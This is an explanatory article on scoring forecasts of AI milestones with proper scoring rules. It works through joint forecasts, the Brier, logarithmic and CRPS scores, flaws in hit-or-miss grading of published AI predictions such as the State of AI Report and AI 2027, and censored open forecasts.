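# Scoring Forecasts of When an AI Milestone Is Reached, at What Level and by Whom

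## What does an AI milestone forecast say, and what makes a scoring rule proper?

An AI milestone forecast is a prediction that an AI system will reach a stated level of capability. It usually gives a date and often names a company. AI companies announce such forecasts as targets, traders bet on them in prediction markets, and forecasting sites pose them to the public as questions. A *scoring rule* is a function that compares a forecast, expressed in probabilities, with what happened and returns a numerical score.

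The theory of scoring rules developed around weather forecasts. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. In 1956 John McCarthy clearly stated the condition such a rule has to meet, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Under a rule that meets this condition, called a *proper* rule, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probabilities they actually hold. AI milestones are harder to score than the chance of rain, because one forecast can combine a date, a level and a company, and the forecaster may be right about the company and wrong about the date.

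### One sentence from OpenAI

OpenAI reported "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028" in its post *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026). The date is March 2028, the capability level is "automated AI researcher", and the company is OpenAI.

OpenAI's 2026 goal for an AI research intern has no probability attached, so a scorer can't tell whether it reflects a belief of 30% or 95%. When OpenAI first announced the goal in October 2025, its chief executive Sam Altman added "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. A columnist at The Information nonetheless took it as a "very specific prediction".

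The date needs only a small clarification, such as whether "by March" includes March 31. The company needs a little more, since a forecast that OpenAI will build such a system is different from a forecast that OpenAI will build it first. The level is the hardest part to define, because OpenAI's description of the goal has changed. In October 2025 the goal was a "true automated AI researcher". In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, kept the date but wrote that AI systems may by then do "a significant fraction of our research" in tandem with human staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* treated this as a retreat from full autonomy. By September the goal was again an automated researcher, now "under human supervision", and Fortune (2026) described it as a system that could set its own research questions.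 A system that exists in March 2028 could easily meet the June wording and fail the October one.

This has already happened with a nearer target. OpenAI's September post also reported that the company had, by its own measurements, reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, afterwards put the probability that the announcement met a stricter definition at 43%, largely because that definition contained the word "autonomous". The 43% was a forecast of the *resolution*, the official decision on how a question came out, since the date and the company were already known.

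A benchmark score defines a level more precisely than a job title does, but the score can vary with how the model is run. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an AI agent gets no instructions and has to work out the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness, the software that feeds a model its task and stores its notes. Astra scored 99.9% in a different harness that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, and 38.6% in the standard harness at medium reasoning effort. Whether a forecast that "a model will pass 50%" is true therefore depends on settings that the question writer has to choose beforehand.

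### A probability for every combination

Most questions on forecasting sites leave one dimension open and fix the others. Good Judgment Open (2026) asked which organisation's model would rank first on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam on December 18, 2026, so only the organisation was in doubt. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* left the level open instead. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market, divided their probability among bands of ten percentage points and put the most, 20%, on a best score between 30% and 40%.

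Two more Manifold markets concern the same event. In *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, traders at one point put 15% on a date before July 2026 and 52% on a date before January 2027, which leaves 37% for the second half of 2026. In *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, they put 32% on OpenAI. These figures don't determine the probability that an OpenAI model would get there first in the second half of 2026. It could be 32%, if traders thought OpenAI would be first only if the date fell in those six months, or 0%, if they thought OpenAI could be first only at some other time, or anything in between. ARC Prize published Astra's result on September 3, 2026, so the outcome that mattered was a combination of lab and date that neither market gave a probability for.

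A *joint forecast* closes this gap by giving one probability to every combination of date, level and company, plus one to "not by the deadline". The made-up forecast below, which serves as the running example, is about the first model to reach 70% on a named benchmark. The level is fixed at 70%, and the example includes only two labs to keep it small. A real question would also need a column for any other lab.

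| | Lab A first | Lab B first | Neither | Total for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | 0.40 |
| Second half of 2027 | 0.15 | 0.15 | | 0.30 |
| Not in 2027 | | | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total for the company | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The totals on the right are the *marginal forecast* for the date (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), and the totals at the bottom are the marginal forecast for the company (0.45, 0.25, 0.30). If forecasters leave out the "neither" cell, their probabilities add up to only 0.70, and they get no score for a year in which the milestone isn't reached.

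The five inner cells show a *dependence* between date and company that the totals do not. If the milestone comes early, lab A is three times as likely as lab B to have reached it, but if it comes late, the two labs are equally likely. A rival forecaster could have the same totals and no dependence by giving lab A the same share (0.45 out of 0.70) in both halves of the year. The rival's probabilities would then be 0.257 for lab A and 0.143 for lab B in the first half, 0.193 and 0.107 in the second, and 0.30 for neither. Scoring the date and the company separately gives these two forecasters equal scores, whatever happens.

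### Proper and strictly proper

Let *q* be the probabilities that a forecaster believes and *p* the probabilities that the forecaster reports. Let S(*p*, *i*) be the score when outcome *i* happens. Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as losses, so that lower is better, and the same convention holds here. The forecaster's expected score is the average over all outcomes, weighted by belief:

S(*p*, *q*) = Σ *q*ᵢ S(*p*, *i*)

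The rule is **proper** if S(*q*, *q*) ≤ S(*p*, *q*) for every *p* and *q*, which means that no report has a better expected score than the honest one. It is **strictly proper** if equality holds only when *p* = *q*, so that every dishonest report has a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a standard reference, defines scores as rewards instead, which only flips the sign.

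A rule whose loss is 1 minus the probability the forecaster gave to what happened isn't proper, although it sounds fair and is many people's first idea. For example, suppose the yes-or-no question is whether any lab will reach 70% in the first half of 2027, which the forecaster in the running example believes has a chance of 0.40.

- Reporting 0.40 has an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.
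- Reporting 0.20 has an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44.
- Reporting 0 has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.40.

So the forecaster does best by claiming that the milestone is impossible, while believing that it has a 40% chance. On all five cells, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.765, which is worse than the 0.70 for claiming certainty that lab A will win in the first half, although the forecaster thinks this claim is probably false. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the help page of a large forecasting site, shows the same failure with a die. Someone who knows that a six has a one-in-six chance gets a better average score under this rule by saying 5%.

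Forecasts of an exact date have the same problem. Gneiting and Raftery show that a forecaster whose beliefs follow a bell curve can get a better expected score from this kind of rule by claiming that the value is certain to fall in a narrow window around its centre. For example, a forecaster who thinks "some time in 2027 or 2028, most likely around New Year" would have a reason to announce "December or January, for certain".

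The *Brier score* repairs this by squaring. For a yes-or-no event it is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the reported probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The proof that it is proper takes three lines. A forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a loss of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²
= *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*
= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not contain *p*, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. The other term is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise. Expected loss is therefore lowest only when forecasters report what they believe, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. For a forecaster whose belief is 0.40, the expected loss is 0.24 for reporting 0.40, 0.28 for reporting 0.20 and 0.40 for reporting 0.

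Some rules are proper without being strictly proper. One example from Gneiting and Raftery is the zero-one score, a close relative of hit-or-miss grading, which depends only on whether the forecaster's most probable outcome comes true. Under this rule, someone who believes the date probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 has an expected loss of 0.60 whether they report those probabilities or 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, so an honest report does no better or worse than an exaggerated one.

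### Three rules, worked on the example

The **logarithmic score** is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

S(*p*, *i*) = −ln *p*ᵢ

The running example scores −ln 0.30 = 1.204 if lab A reaches 70% in the first half of 2027, and −ln 0.10 = 2.303 if lab B does. The proof of propriety uses the fact that ln *x* is never greater than *x* − 1. If a forecaster believes *q*, the expected advantage of reporting *q* instead of *p* is Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ), which equals −Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ). This last sum, before the minus sign, is at most Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ), which is 0 because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. So the advantage is never negative, and is zero only if the two reports are the same.

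The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the cell that came true, and the loss has no upper limit. A forecaster who gave a probability of 0 to something that then happens has an infinite loss. Metaculus points out that, near certainty, becoming more confident can worsen the score much more than it can improve it: moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by about 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by about 2.3 if not.

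For several outcomes, the **Brier score** is the sum of the squared differences over all cells:

S(*p*, *i*) = Σⱼ (*p*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)²

where *y*ⱼ is 1 for the cell that came true and 0 for the others. It is proper because each term is, and a sum of proper scores is proper. If lab A gets there in the first half, the running example scores (0.30 − 1)² + 0.10² + 0.15² + 0.15² + 0.30² = 0.635. The worst possible loss is 2. (With only two outcomes the sum is double the yes-or-no version above, a common source of confusion when people compare published Brier scores.)

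Neither rule is sensitive to distance. Suppose one forecaster was certain of the first half of 2027 and another was certain of the second half, and the milestone comes in January 2028. Both have a Brier score of 2 and an infinite logarithmic score, though one of them missed by a few weeks and the other by more than six months. The **continuous ranked probability score**, or CRPS, does take distance into account. It is the Brier score added up over every possible cut-off date:

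CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the reported probability that the milestone will have happened by date *x*, and 1{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if it had happened by then and 0 if not. Gneiting and Raftery note that the score is in the same units as the thing forecast, which for a date means days or months, and that for a forecast of one exact date it equals the size of the error. If we read OpenAI's target as a firm forecast of March 2028 and the automated researcher arrives in September 2028, the CRPS is six months. A forecaster who had put half the probability on March and half on September would have scored 1.5 months.

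The running example has only two cut-offs, the end of June and the end of December 2027, so the integral becomes a sum of two Brier scores. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the manual of a software package for forecast evaluation, calls this sum the ranked probability score. The forecaster's probability that the milestone will have happened is 0.40 by the end of June and 0.70 by the end of December. If it happens in the second half of the year, the score is (0.40 − 0)² + (0.70 − 1)² = 0.25. The version with exact dates would need something more, because the forecast doesn't assign the 0.30 for "not in 2027" to any date.

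| What happens | Probability | Logarithmic score | Brier score, five cells | Ranked probability score, date only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, first half | 0.30 | 1.204 | 0.635 | 0.45 |
| Lab B, first half | 0.10 | 2.303 | 1.035 | 0.45 |
| Lab A, second half | 0.15 | 1.897 | 0.935 | 0.25 |
| Lab B, second half | 0.15 | 1.897 | 0.935 | 0.25 |
| Neither in 2027 | 0.30 | 1.204 | 0.635 | 0.65 |

In the last column, the forecaster gets the best date score if the milestone comes in the second half, even though they thought the first half was the most likely period. This is because the second half is in the middle, next to both of the other periods, so none of the forecaster's probability is far from it. Like any score for a date, this one doesn't depend on which company reaches the milestone. Companies have no natural order, so there is no obvious way to say that a forecast of lab B was "nearly"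 right. The energy and variogram scores extend the idea of distance to several dimensions at once.

### What the property does not promise

A good probability forecast is calibrated and sharp. *Calibration* means that events happen about as often as forecast, so about 30% of the things a calibrated forecaster calls 30% likely happen. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the probabilities are, regardless of what happens afterwards. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim as the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

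Propriety concerns expected scores, so a worse forecast can still score better on a single outcome. Suppose a bolder forecaster gives 0.90 to lab A in the first half and 0.025 to each of the other four cells. If lab A does win in the first half, the bold forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, 0.105 against 1.204 for the running example. If the running example's probabilities are right, this will happen 30% of the time, and anyone judging by that one outcome would conclude that the worse forecaster was much better. But the bold forecast's expected score is far worse, at 2.61 against 1.52. Metaculus makes the same point with a yes-or-no question and says that scores on individual questions are "not very informative".

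It can take many questions to tell a better forecaster from a worse one. Suppose every event on a list has a true chance of 40%, and one forecaster always says 0.40 while another always says 0.60. Under the Brier score, the second forecaster gets the better score whenever more than half of the events happen. The chance of that is 40% for one question, still about 15% for 25 independent questions, and below 2% for 100. An error of 0.20 is fairly large, and telling 0.40 from 0.45 takes many more questions. AI milestones are also not independent, because one strong model can settle a dozen questions at once.

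Waghmare and Ziegel point out that a proper rule ranks the ideal forecaster first in the long run, but that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. Suppose a milestone has a 2% chance of being reached, and one forecaster says 0.1% while another says 6%. Over many such questions, the first forecaster gets the better Brier score, because 0.1% is closer to 2%. The second gets the better logarithmic score, because the first has a very large loss on the rare occasions when the milestone is reached. Anyone concerned about failing to anticipate a sudden jump in AI capability will probably prefer the logarithmic ranking, and has to choose it before the results are known.

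## What goes wrong when forecasts are graded as hits, partial hits and misses?

People who review old AI forecasts often grade each one against what happened as a hit, partial hit or miss, which is simpler than using a scoring rule. Readers understand these grades at once, and a grader can assign them even if the forecaster never stated a probability. Three published examples are the State of AI Report's record of its own predictions, a review of the scenario *AI 2027* by the people who wrote it, and a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025.

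### The State of AI Report's record

The investor Nathan Benaich has published the State of AI Report every autumn since 2018. Each edition ends with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. By the ninth edition, *The State of AI Report 2026*, 69 predictions had been graded, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count and 57% if a partial hit counts as half a hit, according to the report's page on its own accuracy.

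Giving half credit for partial hits changes which year looks worst. The 2018 predictions had three hits and one partial hit out of eight, which is 38% on hits alone and 44% with half credit. The 2025 predictions had two hits and five partial hits out of ten, which is 20% on hits alone and 45% with half credit. So 2025 is by far the worst year on hits alone, but with half credit it comes out just ahead of 2018.

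The accuracy page defines a partial as a prediction that had the right direction but failed a specific condition. It may have named the right event at the wrong size or the right trend through the wrong actor, or the outcome may have approached a threshold without crossing it. The page does not list a wrong date as a reason for a partial. A 2018 prediction that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war was marked a miss in 2019, although chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022. Other graders are more lenient about dates. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of other people's forecasts, gives "False, but close" to a forecast that an openly available model would reach the level of OpenAI's o3 by the third quarter of 2025, because a comparable model came out in the fourth.

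The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and tells readers to treat partial hits "with appropriate suspicion". It publishes a reason for every verdict, so anyone can check them. Several verdicts on its page *AI predictions for 2027*, which lists them all, are hard to reconcile with each other.

| Prediction | Published reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Small models match the best accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet (90.88%) with a tenth of the parameters | A model with about a fifth of the parameters reached 89.53% | Hit |
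| A quantum computing breakthrough at Google leads to at least five start-ups in quantum machine learning | The breakthrough came, but only about four start-ups | Partial |
| Someone spends over $1 billion training a single model | "Not quite yet" | Miss |
| A generative AI media company comes under investigation for misuse in the 2024 US election | "Not yet, but there's still time" | Partial |
| Strong results from Apple's on-device research speed up personal AI | Apple shipped on-device AI, but its research didn't drive the trend | Miss |
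| NVIDIA announces a strategic relationship with an AGI-focused organisation | NVIDIA invested in several of them | Partial |

The ImageNet prediction counts as a hit even though the model failed both of its conditions. The election prediction received half a point while its outcome was still open, which was a reason to wait rather than to give partial credit. The Apple prediction is graded a miss, although the accuracy page calls it the cleanest example of "the right trend and the wrong protagonist", which the page defines as a partial hit.

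One prediction also became broader between editions. The 2023 edition forecast that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. The 2024 edition changed this to "acquires or builds" and marked it a hit. The list of verdicts notes the change, but the accuracy page says that the original wording is never edited.

The grading looks especially generous for three of the hits: the ImageNet prediction, the chip company prediction, and a 2021 prediction that a new type of game-playing agent would surpass human performance in rich game environments, where the published reason for the grade is "progress in this direction". Counting all three as misses would lower the record from 48% to 43% on hits alone, and from 57% to 53% with half credit for partial hits. That is a fairly small change. Partial credit causes a larger problem because it affects what a forecaster chooses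 to predict.

### How half credit changes the best call

In the running example, lab A or lab B may be the first to reach 70% on a benchmark in 2027. If the probability of "neither" rises from 0.30 to 0.35 and the other four probabilities shrink in proportion, "neither" becomes the most likely of the five outcomes. In this version, the forecaster has to name one outcome, and the grader gives a full point if it comes true and half a point if exactly one detail, the lab or the date, is wrong.

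| What happens | Probability | Grade for naming "lab A, first half" | Grade for naming "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, first half | 0.279 | 1 | 0 |
| Lab B, first half | 0.093 | ½ | 0 |
| Lab A, second half | 0.139 | ½ | 0 |
| Lab B, second half | 0.139 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither in 2027 | 0.350 | 0 | 1 |
| **Expected grade** | | **0.39** | **0.35** |

The forecaster thinks "neither" is the most likely outcome but scores better by naming lab A in the first half, which has a probability of only 0.28. Readers will naturally mistake the published call for the forecaster's best guess.

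This happens because a prediction that nothing will happen can only be a hit or a miss, while a prediction of an event can earn half a point in several ways. Under this rule the forecaster should say "neither" only when its probability is above 0.38. If only hits score, the threshold is 0.30, the point at which "neither" becomes the most likely cell. If a wrong company earns half a point and a wrong date earns nothing, which is closer to the State of AI Report's definition, the threshold is 0.33. A record graded this way will therefore tend to contain more predictions of dramatic events than the forecasters' beliefs justify.

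Half credit can also reward a forecaster for adding a detail that makes the forecast less likely to be true. The forecast "some lab will reach the milestone in the first half of 2027" has a probability of 0.37, so its expected grade is 0.37 if it is graded only as right or wrong. Adding "and it will be lab A" raises the expected grade to 0.39, because the forecast can now earn half credit for being partly right.

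A near miss can still score better than a wild one. The CRPS gives credit for a nearly right date without giving forecasters a reason to misreport, and some rules for joint forecasts do the same for several dimensions at once.

### Grading *AI 2027* by its speed

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario that narrates AI progress month by month up to an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), by the same writers, grades the parts about 2025. It gives each numerical prediction a *pace multiplier*, where 1 means progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means it moved half as fast.

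Measuring how late a milestone arrived is more informative than grading the forecast as a hit or a miss. The scenario forecast that the leading AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value by October. A strict grader would record only a miss. The scenario's revenue forecast of $18 billion a year was slightly below OpenAI's actual figure of about $20 billion. The clearest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The scenario forecast that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%.

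The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Averaging within categories first and then across them gives 58–66%, and the graders use 65% as the headline. Averaging over the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The difference comes largely from compute, the computing power used for AI, because 7 of the 15 predictions concern it and compute growth was mostly on pace. The graders prefer the lower figure because they think compute says less about the pace of AI than other areas do. That argument is sensible, but they made it in the same post that reported the results, and someone could argue just as sensibly for weighting all 15 predictions equally.

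The choice affects their conclusions about the future. If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, they write, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then move this later because they expect growth in compute and staff to slow. The same arithmetic with the 84% median, counting from April 2025, gives roughly May 2027 to mid-2028.

For one of the predictions, there is some doubt about what was predicted. The evaluation organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human would need. On the version that requires 80% reliability, progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published graph, which contained an error. Progress was therefore either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on which one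 is treated as the forecast.

The multiplier doesn't account for which company reaches a milestone. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads the other labs by 3–9 months. The authors judge in their comments on the text that the real gap between the top US companies is 0–2 months, but the 65% doesn't reflect this. A reader commenting on the post asked how the authors could grade the claim at all without saying which company they think is in front.

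A pace below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the forecasters were too bullish either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the pace at 70–90% by October 2026 and points out that *AI 2027* described its authors' modal forecast, the single most likely path, not their median. If a milestone could come much later than the most likely date but only slightly earlier, the mode falls before the median. The scenario had an AI that codes better than the best human engineers in March 2027, while *2025 in AI predictions* gives the authors' rough median at the time as 2028. At 65% of the scenario's pace, such a system would arrive around March 2028. The headline grade looks like a failure, but it is about what the authors' median implied. A score for their whole probability distribution would have shown this.

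### A survey with probabilities

The forecasting group AI Digest asked the public to forecast AI progress in 2025 through its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, in which all questions were optional. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared the median answer on each question with the outcome. The first five rows below are benchmarks.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
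|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk rating rises to medium | 60% likely | Yes |
| Its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises to high | 30% likely | Yes |
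| Its persuasion rating rises to high | 40% likely | Void |
| Its model autonomy rating rises to medium | 65% likely | Yes |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on the risk ratings and real-world effects. The medians support that, but they don't show how confident people were. Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. For FrontierMath, where the median was almost exactly right, 76.5% of the ranges contained the true value. For SWE-bench Verified, where the median was seven points too high, 87.0% did. People were most overconfident about revenue, where only 57.7% did.

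For the yes-or-no questions, the review treats 60% and 65% as having correctly anticipated a "yes" and 30% as an underestimate. In effect this is the zero-one score again, with a cut-off at 50%, and it gives the forecasters two out of three. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the median forecasts score 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.49 on the three questions that resolved, a total of 0.77. Answering 50% each time would have scored slightly better, at 0.75. Three questions are far too few to say much about the forecasters, but they show that grading forecasts as right or wrong can make them look much better than the Brier score does.

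The persuasion question is void because OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025. For a while the organisers expected the chemical and biological question to be void too. In May, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) wrote in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that both would resolve as ambiguous because the new framework tracked those dangers differently. Epoch AI's final table nevertheless lists the chemical and biological question as a "yes". A forecaster who gave it a 30% chance therefore received a Brier penalty of 0.49. A "no" would have meant a penalty of 0.09, and a void question would have meant none.

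The revenue question had a different defect. Its starting value of $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and Epoch AI thinks the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. A person who expected revenue to triple would have answered $14 billion from the first number and $19 billion from the second. Both are far below the actual $30.4 billion, so the forecasters were still much too cautious, but part of their error came from the question. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her own answer of about $17 billion probably came from multiplying the survey's baseline.

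The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a leaderboard of 413 people, with separate ranks for the 138 who answered before OpenAI announced o3 and the 275 who answered after. The ranks had to be separate because o3 raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open. Epoch AI mentions scores from around −6 to 2, with higher scores better and group averages close to zero, which suggests that the organisers scored people relative to each other. Neither post gives the formula. The survey page stated only that those who "score well" might appear on a leaderboard, so respondents could not tell whether the scoring rule was proper when they answered. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project chose the scoring method and decided the resolutions, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard.

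### Wording that nobody can settle

The last of the State of AI Report's nine predictions for 2027 is, in full, "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence). Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), sorted the nine by how easily an outsider could judge them a year later. Four are easy to judge because a law, a product launch or an official statement would settle them. Two depend on companies disclosing an incident, and two on how somebody measures success. Lee calls the ninth, "AGI 2027", impossible to grade.

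For comparison, Lee cites a panel of experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which defined AGI as AI that outperforms experts in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. The experts' median date was 2050. A gap of 23 years between two forecasts of "AGI" may therefore reflect different definitions more than different views among forecasters. Lee also gives the opposing argument that, because choosing a definition nearly decides the answer, leaving the term undefined might be more honest. That seems wrong for a forecast that someone intends to grade, because the forecasters will have to choose a definition in 2027 anyway, and by then they'll know which one makes them right.

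Stating a probability doesn't solve this by itself. In January 2026 Cotra listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones at 20%. She reviewed them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). One of the 20% tasks was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish. By August AI agents had proved or refuted more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. She decided that AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit". Her Brier score on that item is 0.64 if the task counts as achieved and 0.04 if it doesn't. The difference of 0.60 is larger than the 0.40 she would total across all ten items if every 80% task succeeded and every 20% task failed.

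When a forecast has neither a probability nor a threshold, graders can disagree completely. The media blogger dantaylorwatt, in *AI predictions 2025 report card*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to mark 16 predictions out of ten. "Microsoft and/or Amazon will acquire a major AI startup" got 1, 0 and 10. Gemini's 10 was an extreme case, based on an acquisition that never took place. But the prediction that Amazon's assistant would become the default in many homes got 4, 3 and 7 without any such obvious error, because it didn't specify how many homes counted as "many".

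### Are bold predictions worth more?

The State of AI Report has a good reply to anyone who finds 48% unimpressive. It argues that most of its calls are about unlikely events, and that "Predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing". It prefers calls that are "wrong in an informative way".

Easy predictions can raise a hit rate. Five of the 69 predictions on their list say that something will stay as it is or fail to happen, such as NVIDIA not completing its purchase of the chip designer Arm, or challengers not denting NVIDIA's position. Four of these were hits and one was a partial hit, while the other 64 predictions have a hit rate of 45%. The easiest was probably the 2019 prediction that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles that year, when the leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million. The AI Futures Project also admits that one passage of *AI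 2027* was "an easy one", since it was already true when the scenario came out. Similarly, a set of tornado forecasts from 1884 looked very accurate mainly because tornadoes are rare.

A proper score can measure whether a bold call is informative, if there is a probability to score and a reference to compare it with. Suppose informed observers give an event a 10% chance and a forecaster says 40%. If it happens, the forecaster's logarithmic score is better than the observers' by 1.39, and if it doesn't, it is worse by 0.41. If 40% is the right probability, the forecaster gains 0.31 per call on average. On an easy call, where observers say 95% and the forecaster correctly says 97%, the average gain is only 0.005. The bold forecaster therefore gains about sixty times as much, without anyone having to make allowances for boldness.

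The State of AI Report gives neither number. If informed observers would have given its calls a 15% chance on average, 48% is an excellent record, but if they would have given them 60%, it is a poor one. According to the accuracy page, most of the calls were unlikely. That is plausible for many of them, but the page can't show how unlikely they were.

The second part of the defence, that a bold miss can be informative, holds when the prediction includes a number. In 2025 the authors predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents, and that spending on advertising by such agents would reach $5 billion. Neither threshold was reached. Lee considers this the most useful of that year's predictions, because readers can learn from the miss that agent shopping exists but is still small. They will learn nothing from "AGI 2027", although it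 is a bolder prediction.

Verdicts also discard any probabilities that forecasters give. Aidan McLau, for instance, put the chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025 at 60%. *2025 in AI predictions* grades the forecast "False". McLau's Brier score is 0.36, while a forecast of 95% would have scored 0.90 and received the same verdict.

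## How can a forecast date be scored when the event may not have happened yet?

Many forecasts about AI milestones are still open when someone wants to grade them. A person who wrote in 2025 that a milestone would probably come around 2030 can't get a final score in 2026 if it hasn't happened yet, and if it never happens, there will never be a date to compare with the forecast. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They know only that these patients survived at least that long, and they call the outcome *censored*, or more exactly *right-censored*, because the missing information lies to the right on a timeline. Researchers in their field, survival analysis, have worked for decades on how to judge predictions from such incomplete data.

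### Dropping the open forecasts, or waiting for them

The easiest policy is to score only the forecasts whose event has happened. Suppose a scorer does this at the end of June 2027 in the running example, where the forecaster believes the milestone has a 40% chance of coming in the first half of the year. If the forecaster reports a probability *p* for the first half, the logarithmic loss is −ln *p* if the milestone has come, and there is no score if it hasn't. The expected loss is therefore 0.4 × (−ln *p*), which is 0.37 for an honest report of 0.40 and zero for a report of 1. This policy gives the forecaster the best expected score for reporting certainty that the milestone will come by the end of June, even though the forecaster thinks it probably won't.

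Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, used a simulation to show that scoring only the events that have already happened can favor a forecaster who predicts them too early. They simulated 10,000 products, each with a time to failure made up of three random parts. One forecaster knew the first two parts and had the right probabilities for the third. Another knew the same two parts but expected the third to be, on average, half as long as it really was. When every failure date was known, the first forecaster had the better average CRPS, 0.495 months against 0.576 (lower is better). When forecasts were scored after four months, using only the 21% of products that had already failed, the second forecaster did better, with 0.237 against 0.315.

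Scoring each question only once it closes gives a similar bias. A question such as "Will any lab reach 70% in 2027?" can close early only with a "yes", because a "no" isn't certain until the year ends. If there were 100 independent questions like this, each with the probabilities of the running example, about 40 would have closed by the end of June, all with "yes", and a forecaster who said 70% on each would look much too cautious. By the end of December there would be about 70 "yes" and 30 "no" answers, and the same forecaster would look well calibrated. The bias is worse for "when" questions with no deadline, because forecasters who expect late dates wait longest for any credit.

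Most of a forecaster's predictions may still be open when the record is scored. When the foundation Open Philanthropy reviewed its own predictions, 743 out of 2,850 had come due. Its Brier score on those was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.250 it would have got by always saying 50%. If each prediction comes due at a deadline set in advance, the 743 aren't biased towards events that happened. But they will be mostly short-range predictions, so the score is weak evidence of how well the foundation forecasts the distant future.

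### Scoring everything up to a fixed date

The method that Taggart and colleagues set out also uses cases where the event has not happened yet. The scorer chooses an evaluation date τ in advance and replaces the event date with τ if the event has not happened by then. The scorer then keeps the forecast's probabilities for dates before τ, combines the rest into "not yet", and compares the forecast with the outcome using a proper scoring rule. The score is provisional, in that the scorer can calculate another at a later date without contradicting the first.

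For the CRPS, this means stopping the integral at the evaluation date:

CRPS_τ(*F*, *t*) = ∫₀^τ (*F*(*s*) − 1{*t* ≤ *s*})² d*s*

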